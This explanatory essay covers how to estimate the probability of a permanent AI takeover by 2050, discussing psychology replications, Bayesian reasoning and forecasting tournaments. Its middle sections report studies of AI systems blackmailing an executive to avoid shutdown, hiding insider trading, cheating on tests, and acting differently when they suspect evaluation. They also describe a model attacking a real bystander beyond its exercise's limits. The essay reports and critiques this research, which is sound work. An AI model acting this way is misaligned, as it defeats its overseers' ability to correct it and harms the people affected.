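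In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of these activities either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions (d = 0.92). In 2006, Kentaro Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to a new apartment, either 3 miles away or just outside Los Angeles. Those who imagined the more distant move chose more of the abstract descriptions (d = 0.55). A large meta-analysis, *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (2015), found a medium-sized effect and reported that the results replicated across time, researchers and settings.

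None of this concerns probability directly, but in 2009 Cheryl Wakslak and Trope argued that if people think abstractly about unlikely events, thinking abstractly about an event might make it seem unlikely. They led people to think in either abstract or concrete terms, asked them to estimate probabilities, and reported that those thinking abstractly gave lower estimates. If the same is true of warnings, people may underestimate C merely because they think of it in general terms.

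The economist Robin Hanson brought the theory into debates about the future in a series of blog posts about "near" and "far" thinking. He warned in 2008 that people who think about the distant future will be too confident, rely too much on trends and theories, and pay too much attention to unlikely global events. His warning suggests the opposite correction for C, because an AI takeover is a distant global event and many of the arguments for it are theoretical. So a reader who fully accepted construal-level theory could find reasons in it to move an estimate for C in either direction.

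### The theory in 78 laboratories

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues published the largest test of the theory, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, in April 2026. They collected data from 11,775 people through 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in one of four experiments. Two experiments repeated the original studies of time and place as closely as possible. The researchers designed the other two, on likelihood and social distance, because they could find no suitable studies to repeat.

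The table shows their results below those for concrete wording. The numbers of participants are in brackets, and the wording effects are dz.

| Claimed effect | Original size | Later size |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete wording makes trivia seem truer | 0.48 (46) | 0.08 (246) and 0.11 (220) |
| Distance in time makes people think more abstractly | 0.92 (32) | 0.08 (2,941) |
| Distance in space does so | 0.55 (68) | 0.04 (2,973) |
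| Low likelihood does so | No suitable original | 0.03 (2,936) |
| Social distance does so | No suitable original | −0.27, or 0.006 after a correction (2,926) |

People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. This was the only one of the four effects that was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, though only barely.

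In the experiment on likelihood, people imagined helping a friend who would move house only if a job offer came through. Some read that the friend had a 95% chance of getting the job, and others read 5%. The number of abstract descriptions people chose, out of nine, was only 0.06 higher in the 5% group. Likelihood is the kind of distance that matters most to the argument about C. *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020) had already reported failed attempts to reproduce two earlier experiments on likelihood, with 115 and 120 people where the originals had 20 and 34.

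The experiment on social distance asked participants to imagine someone either like or unlike themselves. Contrary to the theory, they described the actions of dissimilar people less abstractly than those of similar people. A flaw in the form produced this result. Many of its abstract descriptions sound more pleasant than the concrete ones ("securing the house" versus "putting a key in the lock"), and participants chose more pleasant descriptions for people like themselves. Once the researchers adjusted for pleasantness, the effect disappeared.

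The connection between distance and abstract thinking was tiny, but that doesn't seem to be because the experiment was weak. Participants felt that next year was much more distant than tomorrow (d = 0.98), and that a 5% chance was much more remote than a 95% chance (d = 1.98). In earlier tests, scores on the form had also changed a lot when researchers told people to think abstractly (d = 1.42).

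The success of so many earlier experiments is harder to explain. Calderon and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs about 4,900 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of time they found. The median earlier experiment had 70 participants, and the typical chance of detecting an effect that small was about 5%. Unless the true effects were usually much larger, most of those experiments should have failed, and many failures were probably never published.

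A preprint by Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2024) supports this explanation. They reanalysed the data from the 2015 meta-analysis with a method that corrects for publication bias, and the estimated effect of distance on abstraction fell to nearly zero. They also found far more positive results than experiments of that size should have produced.

The corrected estimate deserves some caution. Replication Index's blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method's starting assumptions can pull real effects towards zero. The blog is also critical of the theory itself. Its February 2022 post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* correctly predicted that the 78-laboratory test would find effects well below 0.2. None of the four effects supported the theory by more than 0.08.

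*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes replications of 20 published studies, each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original. The studies were selected at random, so the project avoids the objection a critic might make to Calderon and colleagues, that they chose the wrong studies to repeat. Nineteen of the 20 replications failed, and the average effect was below r = 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

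### The defence

Supporters of the theory blame how Calderon and colleagues ran their test. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the 78-laboratory study, lists participants who were inattentive or answering in a second language, translations that changed the meaning, and ways of creating distance that were weak, confusing or mixed up with pleasantness. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both showing an effect of distance in time.

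Some of these complaints don't fit the results. About 17% of participants failed a question that checked whether they had understood the instructions. When the researchers excluded these participants, the effect of time stayed at 0.08 but was no longer clearly different from zero. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, and neither country nor language seemed to matter. Laboratories whose participants felt the distance more strongly didn't find larger effects.

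The complaint about pleasantness has more merit. For pairs of descriptions that people found equally pleasant, the estimated effect of time rose from 0.08 to 0.12. The flaw in the form therefore probably hid part of a real effect, but the hidden part was also small.

*A case study for optimizing research paradigms* offers the defenders more promising evidence. Each participant thought about both near and distant events, and the researchers refined their measure of abstraction. They found a significant effect of distance in time. Comparing people with themselves can reveal smaller effects, and it is closer to what the safety team does when it considers E and C side by side. But a significant effect can still be very small, as the 78-laboratory result for time shows.

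Measurement is a more serious problem. The Behavior Identification Form measures only whether people think of an action in terms of how or why it is done, but construal-level theory also counts thinking in broad categories instead of narrow examples as abstract. C is abstract mainly in this second way, because "by whatever route" covers many different events, and the form would miss an effect of distance on that kind of thinking. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also raises concerns about design and measurement, and suggests revising the theory as evidence accumulates instead of declaring it a success or a failure. That may be sensible for psychologists, but a reader who wants to correct an estimate needs an effect of known size, and the theory's defenders haven't supplied one.

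### Does abstract thinking make things seem unlikely?

The 78 laboratories changed distance and measured abstraction, so they didn't test Wakslak and Trope's claim that abstract thinking lowers probability estimates. A weak effect of distance on abstraction doesn't prove that abstraction has a weak effect on probability estimates.

The new results remove much of the reason for expecting the reverse link. Wakslak and Trope started from the idea that people associate unlikely events with abstract thinking, and in the largest test of that idea the effect was 0.03. Their finding might still hold for another reason. Someone thinking about how an event could happen will probably notice particular routes to it that someone thinking about why it matters may miss, and noticing routes can raise an estimate, as it does in unpacking. If that explains the finding, the remedy is to look for the routes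 that were missed.

The effect also can't apply to every event if estimates are to stay consistent. If it did, abstract thinking would lower the estimates for both C and the equally abstract claim that AI systems do not permanently take control by 2050. Exactly one of these must be true, so the two estimates should add up to 100%, and lowering one should raise the other.

A team can check this by asking half its members about one claim and half about the other. If the averages were 2% and 90%, they would add up to 8 points less than 100%, and something about the questions might be lowering both answers. The missing points wouldn't necessarily belong to C, though. If the averages were 2% and 98%, abstractness couldn't be lowering both, although the team could still be wrong about C for other reasons.

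### Rewriting the claims

A fixed correction for abstractness would do more harm than good. Multiplying the estimate for C by five because "people discount abstract risks" would raise it from 2% to 10%, and no effect described here comes close to justifying that. Halving the estimate for E because a journalist described it well is no better justified.

Removing the difference in wording is easier than correcting for it. If E is written as a story about a hospital and C as a single dry sentence, the team should rewrite one of them before comparing the two. Making the vivid claim plainer is usually safer than making the plain one vivid, because a vivid account of a takeover has to describe a particular takeover, and each detail can add a condition that isn't in C. The hospital story can be reduced to "an AI agent destroys a large organisation's data" without losing anything essential to E,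 because that is one of the two outcomes E covers.

The claims should also both describe means or both describe outcomes. "An agent runs a delete command" describes a means, while "AI systems take control from humanity" describes an outcome. It would be fairer to compare the second with "a large organisation loses its data, or loses control over who sees it, because of an AI agent". The dates have to stay as they are, however remote 2050 feels, because they are part of each claim.

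A small team is unlikely to be able to measure its own bias this way. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 with 80% reliability takes nearly 800 people split between two versions, so a difference between five colleagues who read the story and five who read the plain sentence will mostly be noise. But rewriting takes only a few minutes and works whether or not the bias exists.

If one person's estimate for E falls from 40% to 10% when the hospital story becomes a plain sentence, the drop is far larger than we would expect from the research on wording. That person should check whether the rewriting accidentally changed a condition or left out a fact about how agents fail.

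## Deciding when a concrete detail is evidence

A new fact about how agents fail can justify a much bigger change in an estimate than new wording can. The size of the change depends on the fact's likelihood ratio, the number that multiplies the odds in Bayes' rule. This ratio is usually clearly different from 1 for a detail that adds grounding, but it is about 1 for a detail that only adds colour, however memorable it is.

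Suppose the safety team's company plans to install an AI assistant that reads and sends email. The team thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that the assistant is dangerous, meaning that in a year of ordinary office work it would threaten somebody to avoid being replaced. A colleague then describes an invented scenario in which the assistant threatens a finance director called Martin at ten to five on a Friday. She could have invented this scenario just as easily if the assistant were harmless, so the team's estimate should stay at 5%.

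If she tests the assistant instead, her result may be evidence. Suppose a dangerous assistant makes a threat in 30% of test scenarios and a harmless one does so in 10%. The table shows what the team should conclude from several results she might report, assuming the scenarios are independent.

| What the colleague reports | Chance if dangerous | Chance if harmless | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
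|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat in the one scenario she ran | 30% | 10% | 3 | 14% |
| A threat in at least one of 17 scenarios | 99.8% | 83% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Threats in exactly 5 of 17 | 21% | 1.7% | 12 | 39% |
| Threats in exactly 2 of 17 | 6% | 28% | 0.2 | 1% |

In the first row, the odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, or about 14%. In the second, they become only 1.2 to 19, or about 6%, because somebody who tries 17 scenarios will probably get a threat out of a harmless assistant too. The transcript she shows the team could be identical in both cases. In the last row, two alarming transcripts should make the team less worried, because a harmless assistant would produce about two threats in 17 scenarios and a dangerous one about five.

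Hearing about the same result again adds no evidence. If the team read three newspaper reports of the single test and tripled the odds each time, it would wrongly end up at 59%.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known test of this kind, called "agentic misalignment", in June 2025. The model ran the email account of a fictional company, with the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown or use the affair against him.

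Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates come from a single scenario, so they don't measure how often AI assistants would blackmail someone in ordinary work. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

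*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises this experiment and much other research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's makers didn't intend. It compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected such examples without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, recorded every session and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

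Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, which they say its designers admit in the supplementary material. They conclude that the result is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived situation. They also doubt that the behaviour is always as sinister as it sounds. A model with two conflicting instructions may waver between them, and they suggest testing whether it wavers in the same way when the instructions are about which dessert to recommend. If it does, much of the alarm comes from the scenario's storyline rather than the model's behaviour.

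The usual reply is that these experiments test whether a behaviour is possible. In an earlier experiment, a model traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers said they treated this single example as "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about likelihood. One clean case is enough to refute the belief that safety training has already removed such behaviour. But if designers can usually find some scenario in which a harmless model turns to blackmail, the office assistant experiment belongs in the second row of the table.

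Anthropic's comparisons between versions of the scenario are more useful than the headline rate. Some models still misbehaved when the scenario contained only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. A company could use this to decide which situations to keep its assistant out of, but it still wouldn't know how often those situations arise in ordinary work.

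The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Claude's attempted blackmail, which Anthropic itself reported, among several results suggesting that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, remains unsolved. That modest conclusion seems right, but the same results are much weaker evidence for C, a permanent AI takeover by 2050. They would also occur in a world where AI agents sometimes blackmail people but never get close to taking control, so the likelihood ratio for C must be nearer to 1 than the ratio for a claim about blackmail.

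### When the model suspects a test

Laboratory results are also hard to interpret because the model may realise it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Anthropic didn't assign those conclusions at random, so the gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. But it is some evidence against the theory that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction.

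Such awareness can weaken both alarming and reassuring results. Suppose the office assistant takes the scenario for a story, and that even a harmless assistant makes threats in 25% of stories. The likelihood ratio of a threat falls from 3 to 1.2, and the new estimate falls from 14% to 6%. Suppose instead that the colleague runs ten scenarios and sees no threats. At the original rates, this should cut the team's estimate from 5% to about 0.4%. But if a dangerous assistant recognises tests and behaves in them exactly as a harmless one would, the estimate should stay at 5%.

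Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports an example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Considering this possibility doesn't mean the model believed it, and the figure doesn't measure how much its behaviour changed as a result.

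Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety testing, comes closer to measuring that. The forum writer cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it thought it was being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge connected those signs to a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell which way to correct the results.

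One way to find out is to change what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, from 34% of runs to 7%. It barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a company that had seen only the 7% would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheats without that line.

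OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its performance a lot if the stated purpose was correct and worsened it a lot if not. So a safety test can exaggerate a danger when the model misunderstands the test's purpose, and applying a general rule that models behave better when watched would have meant adjusting these results in the wrong direction.

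An accident in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing is a strong argument against fully excusing bad behaviour when a model writes that nothing around it is real. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise with internet access, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that belonged to a real person outside the exercise, and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

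The model had described its target as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that belief mattered. They restarted the task in a sealed simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real bystander. With enough of these edits, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking even after 16 edits. When the notes also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

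The investigators suspect something like motivated reasoning, because the model's invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that let it continue. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that can mistake a real person for a simulated one may make the same mistake when doing real work.

Järviniemi and colleagues are equally careful about good news. In 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the later Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers therefore can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, since the newer models may have behaved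 better because they suspected a test.

Results of this sort deserve some weight, but less than they would if the models didn't suspect they were being tested. In a separate set of tests, UK AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged safety research unprompted, but cautioned that the models were increasingly aware of being evaluated. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had also found no confirmed sabotage in four earlier models, which could also tell tests from real use.

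### Arguments with no cases behind them

Critics often call the argument for C speculative because most of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who described the claim that AI could destroy humanity as "very unlikely and speculative". A claim is speculative if it has little grounding, which is different from having a low probability. A poorly grounded claim gives us little reason to change our initial estimate of its probability, whether or not that estimate was low.

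The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that the most worrying risks will tend to be the poorly understood ones, even if everyone reasons well. He thinks people should give a handful of dangers, such as overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, roughly a 10% chance of being major when they first hear of them. Most such dangers turn out to be minor once people understand them, and the estimate falls. If nobody can work out whether a danger is real, the estimate stays at 10%.

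If a team is considering ten risks, each with an independent 10% chance of being major, and research settles the truth about five of them, there is a 59% chance that all five prove minor. The team would then worry only about the five that nobody could study, even though none of its estimates was careless. Garfinkel thinks AI may be partly in the position of those unstudied risks. He adds that it can still be rational to worry about AI most, because the same lack of clarity means the danger could be much worse than it looks.

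One commenter on Garfinkel's post objects that 10% is far too high a probability to assign when one's first reaction to a worry is "maybe". If 99 in 100 such worries would shrink to a 1% chance of disaster on inspection, and the remaining one would prove certain, the starting figure should be about 2%. Garfinkel answers that he means only the few most plausible candidates. Another commenter thinks that building something more powerful than humanity is so plainly dangerous that starting from 50% might not be unreasonable. These disagreements matter a great deal when evidence is weak. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, 5% to 14%, and 0.1% to 0.3%.

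The philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks many estimates of existential risk are exaggerated, less charitably calls the pattern "regression to the inscrutable". As evidence lowers the estimates for dangers people can check, concern moves to dangers they can't. On this view, the fact that evidence has lowered so many past estimates is a reason to trust the remaining ones less.

That is a fair inference if the remaining worries resemble the ones that shrank, but how far to lower the estimate depends on how firm it was. Suppose the 10% came from one major danger among ten earlier cases. Five more cases that all prove minor would make it one in fifteen, or about 7%. A larger cut would need a longer record, or evidence that the same people had made the same mistake each time. If estimates for poorly understood risks are also noisier, the highest of several is probably too high and needs a discount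 that Garfinkel's argument alone doesn't require.

People who worry about C reply that waiting for cases makes no sense when the event can happen only once. That is a sound objection to demanding past takeovers as evidence, but a claim can be supported in other ways. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier nuclear explosions to count, so they calculated from what they knew about nuclear reactions and heat loss, and concluded that such a fire couldn't sustain itself.

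Nobody has equations that reliably predict how future AI systems will behave. Researchers can test parts of the argument about losing control of AI, such as whether systems pursue goals their designers didn't intend or resist correction. They can't yet test whether a loss of control would be permanent or affect all of humanity. A strong result on one part of the argument shouldn't make the other parts more credible.

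### Grey goo and the wrong purpose

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. If the copies also copied themselves, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Journalists and novelists took up the name "grey goo" for self-copying machines that multiply out of control and consume the living world.

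The arithmetic is right, since 36 doublings give about 68.7 billion. It isn't evidence that anyone could build such a machine, or that the machine could find the energy and materials to keep copying itself outdoors. The numbers made the scenario more specific and vivid, but they supported only the mathematics of doubling, which nobody disputed. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that tiny factories wouldn't need parts that could copy themselves in the wild, so an accident of this kind was very unlikely. They were more concerned about deliberate misuse. Drexler also came to regret the term "grey goo."

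The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a much more general warning in *Science* in 1960, naming no particular machine, date or victim. He wrote that if we set a machine going and can't easily interfere with it, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Swoboda and colleagues trace the same difficulty to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat.

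Researchers have since documented many cases that fit the warning. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. In a later experiment, the language model o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games against a powerful chess program. UK AISI has found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. During one hacking test that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testers' systems.

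Even Summerfield and colleagues, who strongly criticize the research on scheming, accept this literature as a good reason to think that AI systems could pursue badly specified goals by harmful means. It covers many kinds of system, and in several cases, including the boat race, the designers were trying to get the system to do something else, so it has a better likelihood ratio than a scenario built to produce blackmail. It supports Wiener's claim that machines will sometimes pursue the wrong purpose. C also requires that people be unable to interfere, which is a separate question, and researchers could restart the boat race whenever they liked.

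These two histories don't show that general warnings are more reliable than vivid, specific ones, because a different pair would suggest the opposite. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working, and they were right. Their warning was as specific as Drexler's, and they had seen damaged seals from earlier flights. In contrast, the general warnings of the 1960s and 1970s that overpopulation would soon bring down civilisation did not come true.

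Four cases can show that each combination is possible, but not how common any of them is, because the person choosing them already knew how they turned out. Searching for successful warnings also favors general ones. Wiener's could have been confirmed by a misbehaving boat, a cheating chess player or many other things, while Drexler's could be confirmed only by one particular machine. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to start with something like every warning about technology printed in *Science* in 1960, including those nobody has quoted since.

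## Putting a number on a risk that has never happened

The safety team can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to move an estimate, but it needs a starting estimate first. For C, a permanent AI takeover by 2050, there are no past cases to base one on, and people's answers can depend heavily on the elicitation format, which is the form in which they are asked to give a probability, such as a percentage or "1 in X".

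The most extreme example comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022. It asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then went back to the same sample, showed people ten events with known probabilities, and asked for the number X in a "1-in-X" chance. The events included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

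The first answer fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Extinction caused by AI would be among the most urgent problems in the world if its probability were 2%, but at 1 in 30 million it would be a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president.

### Two changes at once

The second question used a new format and included examples, so the survey can't show which of the two changed the answers. Separating their effects would take four groups, with each format tested both with and without the examples.

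Some research that isolates the effect of format suggests that it contributed to the drop. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people reading a risk written as "1 in X" see it as about 30 percentage points higher than the same risk written as a percentage. Someone answering a survey works in the other direction, from a feeling to a number. If "1 in 100" sounds more alarming than "1%", a person who wants to say "very unlikely" needs a larger X. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people in Scotland sometimes gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies, such as avalanches per 100 slopes, than in percentages. The 30-point effect is still far too small to explain a factor of 750,000, and it may shrink further for risks below 0.1%.

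The examples probably mattered more. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up to the survey on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*). When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", in which case their X reflects the list more than the risk from AI.

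Percentages can mislead in the same way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15%. People rarely have to tell 1% from 0.001% in daily life, so a small percentage may only mean "I doubt it".

So neither of the survey's answers is the true one. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so its chance of dying out in any 78-year period is about 1 in 13,000. A risk of 1 in 15 million would make humanity more than a thousand times safer than that, even with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so the low figure might be right for natural disasters, but it's hard to see how anyone could be so confident about dangers less than a century old.

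The higher answers have no better support than the lower ones. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) says that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, but this would favour the lower answers only if extinction by 2100 is rare, which is what respondents were asked to judge.

Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely someone in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because she knew something about both causes of death, but it would help her very little in estimating a risk from AI.

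### Have experts taken the same test?

The tournament's designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, anticipated the problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they wanted questions that let people express very small probabilities, and training that gave them practice with probabilities below 1%. But when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the "1 in X" question with examples on experts or superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). It doesn't appear to have published such a test since.

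Experts may be steadier than the public, since many of them had settled views before anyone asked, but wording still affects their answers. *Expert Opinion* reports that in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, average estimates ranged from 9% to 19.4% for questions that look similar. In the survey's 2023 round, the median was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but 10% when the question named a failure to control AI as the cause. The second event is narrower, so rating it as more likely is the same mistake the forecasters in Istanbul made about Poland, although the factor of two here is much smaller than the one in the public survey.

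It is difficult to find out which format gives the best answers because rare events provide so few outcomes to check forecasts against. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent possible disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The probability that none happens is 5% under the first forecast and 74% under the second, so seeing no disasters would favour the second by about 15 to 1. Favouring a forecast of 1 in a million over 1 in 10,000 by the same margin would take about 27,000 possible disasters, none of which happened.

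Karger gets around this by using events that are rare for any one person but common enough across a whole country to be counted, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Researchers can ask about these in several formats and see which gives the most accurate answers. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats worked better. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* had listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's research topics, and in 2025 the institute still described methods for improving such forecasts as future work. Even the most accurate format for lightning deaths, which have a record, may not work for C.

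### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialised in a particular risk such as AI or nuclear war. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers paid for accurate short-term forecasts and for explanations that teammates found useful.

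According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, "extinction" meant the human population falling below 5,000. The table compares the participants' medians with those from the survey.

| Who answered | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
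| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |

The median forecast for extinction caused by AI before 2050, which is C's deadline, was 0.03% among superforecasters and 1.1% among AI experts. Neither figure is an estimate of C's probability, because AI systems could take control permanently and leave most people alive.

The medians also hide enormous disagreement within each group. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of 163 forecasters gave such an extinction a probability of exactly zero. They probably rounded down. A literal zero would mean that no evidence could change their minds, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

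Four months of discussion did little to bring the groups together. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times. Karger thinks news about AI safety during the tournament may explain some of the experts' change. Some of the debates made no progress. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, for example, and a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion.

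*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being shown to be embarrassingly wrong. In support, it points out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern would also fit a sincere belief that most of the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet.

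Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt, made in 2023 with a smaller group. Eleven sceptics, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, debated eleven people who put it at about 25%. Some spent 50 to 100 hours on it and still barely changed their estimates. The participants also judged how various events before 2030 would change their estimates. Based on those judgments, even the most useful event would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

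They agreed much more about the long run. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including some short of extinction, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Some of the disagreement over C may therefore be about its deadline, but the later date can't explain all of the agreement because the question also covered more outcomes.

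### Checking the forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

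| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that one surprise affected all four. Counting it once gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, whereas multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1. The lower ratio still applies only to how fast AI improves, which is a different question from whether people can control it.

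The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did much better than the public, but couldn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes short-term scoring a weak test for C, because someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen can have an excellent record until something dramatic happens.

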